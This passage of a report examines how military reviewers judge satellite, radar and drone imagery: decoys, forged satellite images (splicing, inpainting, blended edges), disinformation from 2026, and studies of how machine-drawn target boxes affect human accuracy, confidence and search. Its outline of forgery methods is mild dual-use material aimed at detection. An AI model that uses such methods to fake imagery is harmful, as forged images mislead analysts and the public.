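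None of these clues is decisive alone. A real truck that has stood all night is cold too. A heater can warm a dummy, a few corner reflectors can strengthen its radar echo, and someone can drive a tractor past to make tracks. But the builder has to do all of this at once and keep doing it, while keeping the decoy cheap enough to be useful. A reviewer with daylight, thermal and radar images of the same place can look for the clue the builder neglected to fake.

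Decoys complicate the case for removing machine marks. Hiding the label "launcher" may help, but a reviewer who turns off every mark also loses the track history and any software comparison of today's image with last week's, either of which can show that the object never moves. Where the marks can be separated, a viewing program could hide the label and keep the history.

### Making a false satellite image

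Forgers can fake a satellite image without building a physical decoy. *Splicing* copies part of one picture into another, *copy-move* duplicates something within the same picture, and *inpainting* uses a generative model to fill in a chosen area. Forgers can also generate the whole scene with a model.

*Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States altered 30 real satellite images to test detection software. Pixels in the source images covered 0.31 m to 1 m of ground, so an aircraft copied pixel for pixel from the sharpest image into the coarsest would look about three times too long. The team therefore matched objects by their size in metres. The inpainting model also worked poorly unless the area to be filled took up 15–30% of the picture,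 so for a small object in a large scene, the team cut out a smaller crop, had the model fill in the object, and pasted the result back.

Hard edges are another giveaway. In a larger dataset, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, blended most of their pasted objects into the surroundings with

*I*ₘ = *αI*ₛ + (1 − *α*)*I*ₜ,

where *I*ₛ is the pasted content, *I*ₜ is the original picture and *α* runs smoothly from 1 inside the object to 0 outside it. Pixels along the border are then a mixture of the two, and there is no sharp line for a reviewer to notice.

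Generating a convincing image of a particular site from scratch was harder, at least with the models of a few years ago. In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*, Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues (2024) had 447 people rate the realism of nuclear power plant images on a scale from 1 to 5, collecting 16,125 ratings. Real images averaged 3.75 and the best synthetic set 3.50. When the researchers made the model follow a specified layout of buildings, the averages fell to between 2.29 and 3.02. A forger who wanted a convincing picture of one known base would have done better to start from a real photograph of it.

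### A forged base in 2026

The best-known forgery of the US-Israeli war with Iran was an altered photograph of the wrong base. In March 2026 the Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted "before" and "after" images that supposedly showed a destroyed US radar in Qatar. Researchers traced the picture to a 2025 Google Earth view of a US base in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. A row of cars was in the same position in the real photograph and the altered one. The image had drawn millions of views by the time researchers traced it.

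Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* describes a Financial Times analysis which found that the picture of the American radar was fake, but that images from the satellite company Planet Labs did show damage to the radar. An analyst who concluded from the forgery that the radar was intact would have been wrong.

The Straits Times article also describes a forged picture that appeared to show that US or Israeli jets had bombed a decoy, an aircraft silhouette painted on the ground in Iran. The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and the news agency AFP found that it contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output.

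These pictures circulated on social media, and military reviewers normally get their imagery through more restricted channels, but the tools for making them are widely available. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* that in July 2026 Google added AI to its satellite images, then paused the feature after journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts objected. The Federation of American Scientists also criticized the feature in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026).

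### How well people spot altered pictures

People identify faked or edited images somewhat better than by guessing, but no published test comes close to military review. In the largest, *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017), online volunteers looked at ten photographs each, half of them edited, with no time limit. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann, 2024), the smallest test and the closest in subject, had four people sort 836 overhead pictures of ordinary land use into real and fake. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 analysts employed by the US government, but on photographs of people.

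| Test | People | False pictures recognised | Genuine pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues, first experiment | 707 | 60% | 72% |
| Nightingale and colleagues, second experiment | 659 | 65% | 58% |
| Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann, three generators together | 4 | 52% | 75% |
| Kamali and colleagues, one of two groups before training | 32 in both groups | 78% | 67% |

The overhead test gives a *d′* of about 0.7, close to the 0.80 and 0.56 that Nightingale and colleagues report. The result depended heavily on the generator. Viewers accepted 57% of the pictures from the best generator as real and 33% from the worst. These percentages won't transfer to current military review, because trained analysts should do better than these untrained viewers, and newer generators should make the task harder than the old ones tested. False alarms deserve as much attention as misses,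 since a reviewer who rejects a quarter of the genuine pictures will soon have to stop acting on suspicion.

Nightingale and colleagues found that people noticed physically impossible changes, such as a shadow pointing the wrong way, more often than plausible ones, such as a boat added to a river. A military forger wants to make plausible changes, but even impossible ones can be hard to spot. The researchers describe an earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo with computer-drawn scenes, in which viewers were almost always right when shadows ran in opposite directions but barely beat chance when the light sources were on the same side of the room.

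Training can help analysts. When Kamali and colleagues gave theirs a 30-minute lesson on the flaws that image generators leave, accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from rejecting fewer real photographs. However, much of the lesson covered hands, teeth, skin and clothing, which don't help with satellite images, and accuracy clearly improved only for portraits. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants judging portraits were right only 54% of the time.

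A higher-quality image file may not help people spot forgeries much. Nightingale and colleagues used compressed images from the web in their first experiment. For their second, they took their own photographs in raw format and saved them without lossy compression. Accuracy was 62%, compared with 66% in the first experiment. The photographs and the task also changed, so this isn't a fair comparison of file quality, but it gives no sign that people could see traces of forgery in images without lossy compression.

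### What the original file makes measurable

The original file's metadata normally records when, where and by which sensor the image was taken, and an analyst can check those entries against the satellite's known orbit. A forger can rewrite metadata as easily as pixels, but then has to make the picture consistent with the new metadata.

Shadows are a good test of that agreement. The date, time and place fix the sun's height above the horizon, and on flat ground an object of height *h* casts a shadow of length

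*L* = *h* / tan *e*,

where *e* is the sun's elevation. With the sun at 40°, a launcher 3 m high casts a shadow about 3.6 m long. If the forger copied it from an image taken with the sun at 60°, the shadow is only 1.7 m. At 30 cm per pixel, that is the difference between 12 pixels and 6, which a person might well overlook but a ruler would not. The shadows should also all point the same way. The test says nothing about a decoy, whose shadow is as real as a tank's.

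Noise is harder to fake. The elements of a sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, and processing adds its own patterns, so a patch of pixels from elsewhere may not match its surroundings. Compression and resizing weaken these traces, so analysts want the earliest available file. In tests by Arndt, Dias and colleagues, objects copied from within the same picture were among the hardest forgeries for software to locate, perhaps because their noise matches the rest of the image.

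The same tests show that forensic software can be much less accurate on unfamiliar images. The researchers trained five programs to separate genuine overhead images from fully synthetic ones, and the best were 99% accurate on images from familiar sources. On images from new sources and new generators, accuracy ranged from 69% to 82%. One program detected 83% of the fakes but recognized only 54% of the genuine images. In a war, the unfamiliar source might be a new drone, and that program would label nearly half of its genuine pictures as forgeries.

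### Comparing with other images

Comparing a picture with another image of the same place avoids much of this, because the analyst doesn't need to recognise the forger's method. The satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to help show that pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger were fake. In *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online*, Full Fact checked an April 2026 picture against satellite views of four bases and found that none had the same arrangement of buildings. An earlier image can also expose a forgery copied from it when details match too closely, as the parked cars did in Bahrain.

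Many satellites also record near-infrared light, which provides a further check on the red, green and blue that make an ordinary picture. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues forged only the three visible channels, because the generative models they used accept no others. Someone with the full recording of such a scene would see an aircraft in the colour picture but bare concrete in the infrared. Near-infrared also helps reveal some decoys, since green paint and living leaves can look alike to the eye but reflect it very differently.

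How well a second image guards against forgery depends on how independent it is of the first. *Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022) reviews methods that convert images from one sensor type to another, which a forger could use to supply a matching infrared or radar picture. If both files came through the same compromised server, their agreement is little evidence that either is authentic. A matching image from a second satellite with a separate ground station is much better evidence.

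*Geo-DefakeHop* (2021) says that government analysts could verify images against other satellites but calls this "prohibitively time intensive", which is probably right for routine imagery. An hour of checking may be justified before a strike on a single launcher, but not for each of ten thousand routine frames. Outside government, the comparison images may not be available at all. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that during the war Planet Labs lengthened its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, and that Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases.

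### What a signature proves

A *digital signature* lets a recipient check whether anyone has changed a file since it was signed. The signing device computes a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if any part of the file does, and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. The plain checksum in the video standard gives no such protection. To pass off false data as genuine, an intruder has to steal the key or get the data into the device before it signs.

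A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of the key signed these exact bytes. If the key is locked inside a camera, the signature also ties the picture to that camera. It doesn't show whether the camera's clock was right, whether anyone was jamming its satellite navigation, or what the object in the picture is made of. If the Russian drones over Ukraine had signed their video, every frame of a wooden launcher would have passed the check. An analyst who took "authentic" to mean "real" would have been more confident in the target, even though the signature gave no good reason to be.

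A missing signature doesn't prove forgery either, since plenty of genuine equipment doesn't sign anything. Watermarks such as SynthID instead mark the output of a particular company's AI tools. Finding one is strong evidence that AI was involved, but Full Fact points out that it can't show whether the tool made the whole picture or edited a real one. The absence of a watermark is little evidence that a picture is genuine, because a forger can use software that doesn't add one.

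Even routine processing, such as cropping, compressing or stretching the contrast of a picture, changes its bytes, so the original signature no longer matches. The reviewer's organisation can fetch the signed original, which is slow over a weak link, or have each program check the incoming signature, record its changes and sign its own output. The second option requires the reviewer to trust every program in the chain. The detector's marks need signing too. If the system signs only the video, an intruder can delete a target from the metadata without invalidating the signature. Signing the frames and detections together exposes such a deletion, but it doesn't show whether the detections were correct.

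## Radar, infrared and optical images read with and without machine aids

Comparing daylight, thermal and radar images of one place can expose a decoy or a forgery if the reviewer can read all three. Most people can read an aerial photograph with little practice, but an untrained reader may not be able to tell a truck from a bush on radar. Military researchers have tested people on radar, infrared and optical images with and without help from software. The software made mistakes even though nobody was trying to deceive it, so the results give some idea of how people cope when its annotations are wrong.

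### A missile launcher in 180 radar pictures

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) gives the fullest account of a test comparing how people read radar images with and without machine aids. The researchers ran it for the US Air Force, which hoped that software could speed up the search for mobile missile launchers. After the 1991 Gulf War there was no evidence that a single Iraqi mobile Scud launcher had been destroyed, and a launcher can move off within three to five minutes of firing.

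In 1995, an F-15 with an improved radar made repeated passes over three vehicles at a base in Florida. One was a real Soviet Scud launcher, 13.3 m long. The others were a 9 m German truck that resembled it and a smaller Soviet communications van. They were parked without camouflage nets, generally within about 45 m of each other, at three sites. The first was open grass and sand, and the second was a road beside a line of trees. The third, which the researchers called "sparse", was the most cluttered because its scattered pines and bushes returned echoes and cast radar shadows.

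Each pixel covered about 1.2 m of ground, so the launcher was about 11 pixels long and the truck about 7. The researchers told observers to look for three bright spots close together and to pick out the launcher by its length. At the resolution of the aircraft's existing radar, about 2.6 m per pixel, the launcher would have been roughly 5 pixels long and the truck roughly 3.5. In the team's earlier study of the same flights, people did better with the sharper pictures.

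The software that placed the boxes was a *constant false-alarm rate* detector. It compares each spot in a picture with its surroundings and picks out the unusually bright ones, using a threshold that ordinary background should exceed at a steady rate. Another program then grouped neighbouring pixels into regions. The team lacked the imagery to train a classifier to sort the regions, so a box meant only that something stood out. The software found as many as 51 regions in a picture, but the researchers boxed only the four with the highest scores, because earlier studies suggested that people would not tolerate more than four false alarms.

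Twelve volunteers from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base took part. None had used radar operationally, although nine had been in earlier experiments with radar pictures. Each saw 180 pictures with boxes and the same 180 without, in separate blocks whose order varied from person to person. They clicked on the launcher and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A click within 10 pixels of the launcher's centre counted as correct.

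In 60 pictures, all four boxes marked background. In another 60, two boxes marked the launcher and the truck, and in the remaining 60, three boxes marked the launcher, the truck and the van. The observers could click outside the boxes and had practised on examples of every kind, so they had reason to know that the boxes could be wrong.

Even the pictures without boxes had been altered considerably. The researchers clipped the brightest and darkest values, stretched the contrast and made some adjustments by eye. They also painted background pixels over the metal reflectors that the test team had left in the scenes.

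### The same accuracy with more confidence

Average accuracy was 79% both with and without the boxes. Correct answers took 5.5 seconds with boxes and 5.4 without. But confidence rose from 4.1 without boxes to 4.4 with them. The rise was largest at the most cluttered site, from 3.1 to 3.8, while accuracy there stayed about the same (63% without boxes, 62% with them).

These comparisons are the most secure results in the study because the same people looked at the same pictures. The boxes raised their confidence without making their answers any more reliable. See and colleagues welcome the added confidence because operators have to trust their decisions under difficult conditions. That may be right for a pilot who has to act within seconds, but it is a drawback in a check before a strike, where a commander will probably use the reviewer's confidence to judge whether the target needs another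 look.

Confidence and accuracy were most clearly mismatched at the cluttered site when boxes marked both the launcher and the truck. Accuracy was only 53%, close to what guessing would produce, yet confidence averaged 4.3, well above the 3.1 that the same observers gave without boxes across all the pictures from that site. The boxes narrowed the choice to two vehicles but did not help observers choose between them. The standard deviation of observers' scores was 6 percentage points, compared with about 11 for sets of 20 coin tosses. There were therefore probably some pictures that nearly everyone got wrong and others that nearly everyone got right.

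A box around a decoy could raise a reviewer's confidence in the same way. The German truck caused confusion without being built to deceive, so a purpose-built decoy should be harder to reject.

In the open scenes, where the launcher was easy to find, the boxes also seem to have slowed people down. Correct answers took 4.3 seconds with boxes and 3.2 seconds without, perhaps because people looked at each box before answering.

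### Whether false boxes made people worse

See and colleagues go further and conclude that an aid whose cues are all false alarms leaves people worse off than no aid. Accuracy was 79% without boxes, 71% when all four boxes were false, and 88% when boxes marked all three vehicles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Site | All four boxes false | Launcher and truck boxed | All three vehicles boxed | All pictures with boxes | All pictures without boxes |
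|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | 95 | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Treeline | 61 | 91 | 96 | 83 | 80 |
| Sparse (most cluttered) | 51 | 53 | 82 | 62 | 63 |
| All sites | 71 | 80 | 88 | 79 | 79 |

The 71% and 79% aren't directly comparable, because the 71% comes from only the 60 pictures in which the detector failed, while the 79% comes from all 180. If those 60 pictures were harder to begin with, people might have scored 71% on them even without boxes.

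Images that were hard for the detector were probably hard for the observers too. The detector looked for spots that were bright compared with their surroundings, and the researchers had told the observers to look for much the same thing. If the detector ranked four patches of background above a 13 m launcher, the launcher's echo was probably weak or the clutter strong, and either would also make the launcher harder for a person to find.

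The averages fit this explanation and the researchers' explanation equally well. If the boxes had no effect, the unaided scores on the three groups of pictures would also be 71%, 80% and 88%, which average just under 80%, close to the actual unaided average of 79%. If all three groups were instead equally hard, at 79%, then false boxes lowered scores by 8 points, boxes on all three vehicles raised them by 9, and the two effects cancelled out.

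See and colleagues do not report the unaided score on the pictures where the detector failed. That score would decide between the two explanations, and the averages for each site leave it very uncertain. At the treeline, for instance, an unaided average of 80% could mean anything from 40% to 100% on those pictures. Every observer also saw those pictures without boxes, so the team must have had the data to calculate the score. The researchers had not originally planned this part of the analysis, which may be why they did not split the unaided scores.

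The longer search times have the same weakness. At the cluttered site, observers took 14.5 seconds to find the launcher when every box was false, against 8.6 seconds without boxes. They took 5.7 seconds when the launcher and truck were boxed, and 4.4 seconds when all three vehicles were boxed. The three times with boxes average 8.2 seconds, close to the unaided time. The times also cover only correct answers, and the statistics imply that this comparison includes 11 observers instead of 12, probably because one person had no correct answers in at least one category.

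Results also varied much more between observers when all the boxes were false. At the cluttered site, the standard deviation was 29 percentage points, compared with 6 when boxes marked the launcher and truck. The average of 51% therefore includes some people who usually found the launcher and others who usually didn't. The false boxes may have misled only some observers, or some may have been better at reading difficult radar images.

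The measure of sensitivity, *d′*, weakens the claim of harm a little further. A launcher was always present, so there was no ordinary false-alarm rate from which to calculate it. The researchers instead used tables for choosing among several alternatives. In that model, each alternative produces some amount of evidence, the target's evidence is higher by *d′* on average, and the observer picks the highest. With three alternatives, the expected share of correct answers is

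*P* = ∫ *φ*(*x* − *d′*) Φ(*x*)² d*x*,

where *φ* is the height of the normal curve and Φ the area under it up to *x*. At *d′* = 0, the observer is guessing and *P* is one third. On this measure, the fall from 1.8 without boxes to 1.6 with false ones was not statistically significant, although the fall in the percentage of correct answers was. The tables also assume that people chose only among the three vehicles. Someone who clicked on a tree was choosing from a longer list, so the published values probably understate how well people could discriminate in clutter.

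One part of the data resembles the effect of a successful adversarial patch, where the detector misses a vehicle that a person can see well. In some pictures of the open site, the software boxed four patches of background and missed all three vehicles. Every observer still found the launcher every time, compared with a score of 86% on pictures with every vehicle boxed. False boxes are unlikely to have helped, so the pictures were probably easy, and people who could read them ignored the bad boxes. They took 4.2 seconds, about a second longer than the unaided average for the site.

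This is mildly reassuring about overlays, but the conditions favoured the observers. They had one small picture, one kind of target and no penalty for taking their time. The launcher was always there, so they never had to decide that a scene was empty, and a cluster of boxes on bare ground could not lead them to stop looking. Nobody measured how often boxes on an empty scene would have led them to report a launcher. The team also started with only 87 pictures and mirrored 11, giving at most 98 for each block of 180, so the observers must have seen many of them more than once.

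Observers could switch the boxes off and on as often as they liked with a button on the control panel, but See and colleagues do not report how often anyone used it. The "aided" results therefore cover people who had boxes available, whether or not they kept them on. The study understates the harm that permanent boxes would do if observers turned off confusing boxes and searched the plain picture. If they left the boxes on throughout, the results cannot be used to judge whether a switch is useful.

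### How good the aid has to be

See and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall benefit to the quality of their detector, which boxed the launcher in only 67% of the pictures and added three or four false alarms. They conclude from earlier research that an aid works best with a hit rate of at least 70% and no more than four false alarms per picture. The studies they review show that better aids help more, though the cut-offs vary.

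Jauer and colleagues (1986) tested radar operators with software that screened the picture for targets. The probability of designating the right target was 0.67 both without the software and when it produced three false alarms per picture. The probability rose to 0.90 with one false alarm and 0.93 with none. The set-ups ranged from a low-resolution radar that people searched by hand to a higher-resolution one with automatic screening, so some of the improvement may have come from a better picture.

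Fulkerson (1980) always boxed the true target, along with one, four or eight false alarms. Participants were faster and more accurate with boxes than without them only when there was one false alarm, although results with four did not differ reliably from results with one. Afterwards, participants said that more than four false alarms were distracting, but that too few were disconcerting.

The number of false alarms does not show whether they fall on vehicles or background. In the Air Force study, accuracy was 88% when the software boxed the launcher, truck and van, and 80% when it left out the van. Strictly speaking, both conditions had three false alarms per picture, but only one box was on background when the van was boxed, compared with two when it was not. See and colleagues suggest that people may see a detector that boxes vehicles as more reliable than one that boxes bushes. Three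 boxes close together also show where the convoy is. The conditions again used different groups of pictures, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the 8-point gap.

Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991), in *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, studied user acceptance rather than user performance. Observers looked at infrared pictures with symbols over possible targets, judged how well the software was doing and rated its tactical value. The researchers varied the software's hit rate from 30% to 90% and its false alarms from eight per display to one or none. Only two of the 16 combinations scored above 50 out of 100, those with a hit rate of 70% or 90% and at most one false alarm per display. None scored much above 60. In a further experiment, reducing false alarms below this level did not change the ratings.

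These users could tell a good detector from a bad one because the researchers showed them the true target locations after they made their ratings. A military reviewer seldom gets this feedback, and almost never for a target that the detector missed. If an opponent lowered the hit rate below the level at which users would reject the software, reviewers might keep using it because nothing on the screen had changed.

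Software that names an object seems to help people at much lower accuracy than software that marks a place. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) had observers sort infrared pictures of ships into seven classes, with software that was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Observers were more accurate with the software at all three levels. Guessing would be right about one time in seven, so advice that is right half the time is still quite informative, and a reader can reject it when the outline plainly doesn't fit. Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) repeated the task with 2 to 8 seconds per picture and found a statistically significant gain only with the software that was right 70% or 90% of the time, and even the best version saved only 0.3 seconds.

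Adams (1991) also used infrared pictures of ships and varied how distorted they were. The aid helped most when it was accurate and the picture was bad, and the Air Force researchers suggest much the same about boxes in cluttered scenes. The kind of sensor is therefore only part of what makes a picture hard to read, and a distant ship in a distorted thermal image may be as difficult for a person as a truck on radar.

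In all of these experiments, either the researchers chose when the aid would fail or something in the scene caused it to fail. An opponent would want it to fail on the launcher and work on everything else. Users could then think a detector with a 90% overall hit rate was excellent even though it missed every launcher that mattered.

### When the reader cannot interpret the picture

*Human performance modelling for image analyst decision support design* (Zelnio and Fendley, 2018) describes a decision aid for classifying objects in optical and radar pictures, based on a study of how analysts do the task. The aid made them more accurate and more confident, but slower. People trusted it more on optical pictures, although their accuracy with it was higher on radar. One explanation is that people trust advice they can check, and they can see that the aid is right on optical pictures, where they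 need it less.

Suppose a reader working alone gets most optical images right but more than half of radar images wrong. This reader has a reasonable chance of noticing a wrong label on an optical image, but can do little to correct a detector on radar. Removing the marks from the radar images would stop the detector from misleading the reader, who would still usually misclassify the object.

An overlay stops helping once the detector fails too often, and that point depends on the sensor. Let *u* be the share of pictures that a reader gets right alone, *r* the share they get right when the aid is right, and *w* the share they get right when it is wrong. If *e* is the share of cases in which the aid is wrong, the reader does better with it as long as

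*e* < (*r* − *u*) / (*r* − *w*).

In an invented example, a reader of optical images is correct 90% of the time without the aid (*u*), 97% when the aid is right (*r*) and 75% when it is wrong (*w*). The aid then helps as long as it is wrong in less than about 32% of cases. If the figures for radar are 45%, 90% and 30%, also invented, the aid helps until it is wrong in 75% of cases. An opponent would have to defeat the radar detector more often than that before the reader did better without it.

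In both invented cases, a wrong aid lowers the share of deceptions the reader catches by 15 points. Removing it would raise the optical reader from 75% to 90% and the radar reader from 30% to 45%, which means the radar reader would still miss more than half of the deceptions. For radar, it makes more sense to train the reader, or to supply an optical picture of the same place, than to hide the overlay.

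The conclusion depends on *w*, and no experiment described here measures it for deliberate deception. The relevance of the gains from Zelnio and Fendley's decision aid to deception also depends on how often the aid was wrong. If it were always right, people could raise their scores by agreeing with it, so higher scores would not show whether they could catch an error. A fair test would make the aid wrong on some pictures and compare people's performance on those pictures with and without it, a comparison the Air Force data could have supported.

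Which sensors' images are useful without annotation also depends on the analyst's experience. The participants in the Air Force study had never used radar at work, and an analyst who has studied radar images for years should have a much higher *u*. An unannotated radar image could be as useful to that analyst as an optical one is to a beginner. Before deciding whether to hide the marks, an organisation could test its own analysts on each sensor without any aid, which would cost less than most experiments.

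### Seconds per picture and hours per search

These experiments found little sign that reviewers are slower on single pictures without machine marks. Zelnio and Fendley found that people took longer with a decision aid. See and colleagues found no overall difference in time, and they cite Entin and Entin (1997), whose participants took about 25% longer with an aid that gave extra information about each object. Reading the machine's output and comparing it with the picture takes time.

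Speed is less useful when more of the answers are wrong. Suppose a reader working alone takes 5 seconds per picture and is right 65% of the time, and with an aid takes 9 seconds and is right 80% of the time. In an hour alone, the reader would judge 720 pictures, getting 468 right and 252 wrong. With the aid, the reader would judge 400 pictures, getting 320 right and 80 wrong. Which is better depends on whether someone else can correct the errors before anyone acts on them.

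All these times are for pictures already in front of the reader, but detectors save most of their time before that point. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes radar software that the US military developed to direct analysts to the parts of a large area that might contain targets. The software starts with the same kind of detector as the Air Force study, then measures features of the bright regions, discards unlikely ones and compares the rest with stored templates. It was meant to improve surveillance of wide areas and reduce analysts' workload, and a test on single pictures doesn't measure either effect.

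Machine aids could save a lot of search time. Each radar picture in the Air Force study covered a square about 610 m on a side, so covering 1,000 square kilometres would take about 2,700 pictures. One person would need about four hours to look through them at 5.4 seconds each, or over six hours at 8.6 seconds each in heavy clutter. These figures are optimistic because they come from people who knew there was a launcher to find and stopped when they found it. Confirming that a picture is empty generally takes longer. A launcher that can leave within five minutes of firing would be gone long before the search ended.

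Analysts can't realistically search the whole area without the detector, but they could check a small random sample of the pictures it left unmarked. Checking 100 pictures at 5.4 seconds each would take 9 minutes. A sample that size would be unlikely to include one hidden launcher among thousands of pictures, though it might show that the detector was regularly missing vehicles. This check would work much better with optical pictures than with radar, for the reasons above.

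A switch that turns the marks on and off, like the one in the Air Force study, takes little to add and lets a skilled reader check the plain image when a box seems doubtful. It helps less if the reader can't interpret radar, and it helps with a hidden target only if the reader has some reason to search outside the boxes.

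## Targets outside the marks: drone operators and image readers

In the 1997 Air Force radar test, every picture contained a launcher, and finding it ended the search. Military reviewers usually don't know how many targets a frame contains. If the detector boxes two trucks and misses a launcher parked behind them, a reviewer who checks both boxes and moves on can judge both correctly and still miss the launcher. The boxes are a problem if they made the reviewer search less of the picture than they would have without them.

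Marks can be shown to do harm only if people find unmarked targets less often when there are marks elsewhere on the screen than when there are none. People would probably find marked targets more often than unmarked ones even if the marks did no harm, because the marks might help with some targets and leave the rest as hard to find as before.

### Expected and unexpected targets from a drone

In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) had 16 military personnel look for camouflaged targets in the terrain below a simulated drone. Half of them steered and half watched. Their second task was terrain association, which generally means matching the ground in view to a map. Cues pointed to some of the targets and were either 100% or 75% reliable.

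The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from targets they did not expect. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, a dissertation that Wickens supervised, Yeh (2000) found that when an unexpected target appeared together with a cued object, people noticed it more often if the cues were only partly reliable. These cues also helped less with expected targets.

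Both changes probably have the same cause. Someone whose cues are always right can look at the marked spot, confirm the target and move on. If the cues are wrong one time in four, that person has to check each one more carefully and, after a wrong cue, search the terrain without help. The extra searching takes time, which reduces the benefit of the cues, but it also means the person looks at more ground where an unexpected target may be.

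A detector's better record on ordinary scenery should lead reviewers to narrow their search further, which is awkward for anyone buying one. Reviewers would search more widely if they knew the detector was failing, but they may not find out. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, note from earlier research that people trust automation less as it becomes less reliable, and that they are more sensitive to its false alarms than to its misses. An opponent who hides targets causes misses, and therefore does little to reduce reviewers' trust in the detector.

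The drone experiment also varied how realistic the terrain looked. People relied more on reliable cues when the terrain was more realistic. Yeh attributes the effects of realism to targets being harder to see in the more detailed scenes, since realism did not directly change how much people trusted the display. Similarly, boxes in the radar test raised confidence most at the most cluttered site. Reviewers may therefore depend on marks most where they are least able to spot a mistake by eye. With only 16 participants, eight of them steering, the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

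### Where the time saving comes from

A simple model of visual search shows how a mark could cause people to miss other targets even if nobody trusts it too much. In the version that Warden and colleagues use, a person inspects one object at a time and stops on finding the target. The average search time is

*S* = *a* + *nT*/2,

where *n* is the number of objects that are not the target, *T* is the time needed to inspect and reject one of them, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The division by two is there because, on average, people find the target about halfway through. A perfect cue leaves only one object to inspect, so the time falls to *a* + *T*.

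*Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, by Warden, Wickens and colleagues, measured the time saved by pointing out the target in a 2022 study of 25 volunteers. Each sat in a room with 32 objects made from toy bricks and wore a headset that could draw an arrow to the right one. The arrow, which was never wrong, cut the average search from 10.2 seconds to 4.87 and the error rate from 18.8% to 7.3%. In the 2023 paper, the team estimated *a* at 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.29 seconds. With those values, the model gives 4.9 seconds with the arrow, almost exactly the measured time, and about 9.2 seconds without it, which is somewhat low.

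Suppose one of the other objects is a second target that nobody has mentioned and no arrow marks. Someone searching without help inspects about half the room before finding the object they were asked for, so they have a roughly even chance of having looked at the second target too. Someone who follows the arrow inspects one object and has almost no chance of seeing the second target. Both stop because they have finished the task, and neither has made an error of trust.

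To be sure of finding the second target, a person would have to inspect everything in the room, which takes about 4.6 + 32 × 0.29 = 13.9 seconds with or without the arrow. In this model, the arrow saves time only because the person leaves most of the objects uninspected. Reviewers who work faster with an overlay may be deciding more quickly what is inside the boxes, but some of the time saved probably comes from searching less of each picture.

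A different kind of cue in the same experiment supports this. When volunteers saw a picture of the target but weren't told where it was, they took 9.21 seconds to find it, hardly less than with no cue. With a small map highlighting the target's position, they took 6.67 seconds, so knowing where to look shortened the search much more than knowing what to look for.

The model is too simple for some pictures. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, points out that an object with a distinctive feature can stand out at once, however many other objects surround it. A tank alone on a runway might catch a reviewer's eye while they were checking a box at the other end, but a tank among parked lorries probably wouldn't.

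The wording of a reviewer's task also affects how much of the image they need to examine. If the question is "Is the object in this box a launcher?", the reviewer can answer after examining the box. If it is "Is there a launcher anywhere in this frame?", they can answer yes as soon as they find one, but they must search the whole frame to justify answering no. An organisation that records only whether reviewers accepted or rejected each box is in practice asking the narrower question, even if its written procedure asks the wider one.

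### What people looked at when software marked the display

Eye-tracking studies can show directly whether people skip the unmarked parts of a picture. Many come from medicine, where *computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks suspicious places on scans. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, ran two experiments with 47 untrained observers, who looked for a T among Ls. An artificial CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the other items.

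According to *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, people searched less of the display with the marks than without them. They spent much more time on the marked areas and less on the rest. Drew told the site that the marks helped people find marked targets about as much as they hindered the search for unmarked ones, so the software gave no net benefit, even though the researchers had designed it to be comparable to a good commercial system.

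If that balance refers to the total number of targets found, the detection rate must have fallen much more for unmarked targets than it rose for marked ones, because there were three marked targets for every unmarked one. As a hypothetical example, if the marks raised the rate for marked targets by 5 percentage points, the rate for unmarked targets would have had to fall by 15 points to keep the total the same.

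An opponent can upset this balance without affecting the reviewer. If manipulation lowers the share of targets the detector marks from 75% to 50%, and the invented gains and losses stay the same, the marks reduce overall detection by 5 percentage points. If the detector improves until it marks 90% of targets, the marks raise overall detection by 3 points.

It can be reasonable to search less outside the marks, especially when time is short, because an unmarked item is less likely to be a target. In Drew and colleagues' display, 25% of targets and 90% of other items had no mark, so the absence of a mark cut the odds that an item was a target to 0.25/0.90, or about 28%, of what they had been.

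The reasoning fails when an opponent chooses which targets go unmarked. If a pattern on the roof hides a launcher from the detector every time, the chance that the launcher goes unmarked rises from 25% to 100%, and unmarked ground is no longer evidence that the launcher isn't there. A reviewer who has correctly learned from months of ordinary imagery that unmarked ground is usually empty will still give it little attention.

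### When unmarked targets are rare

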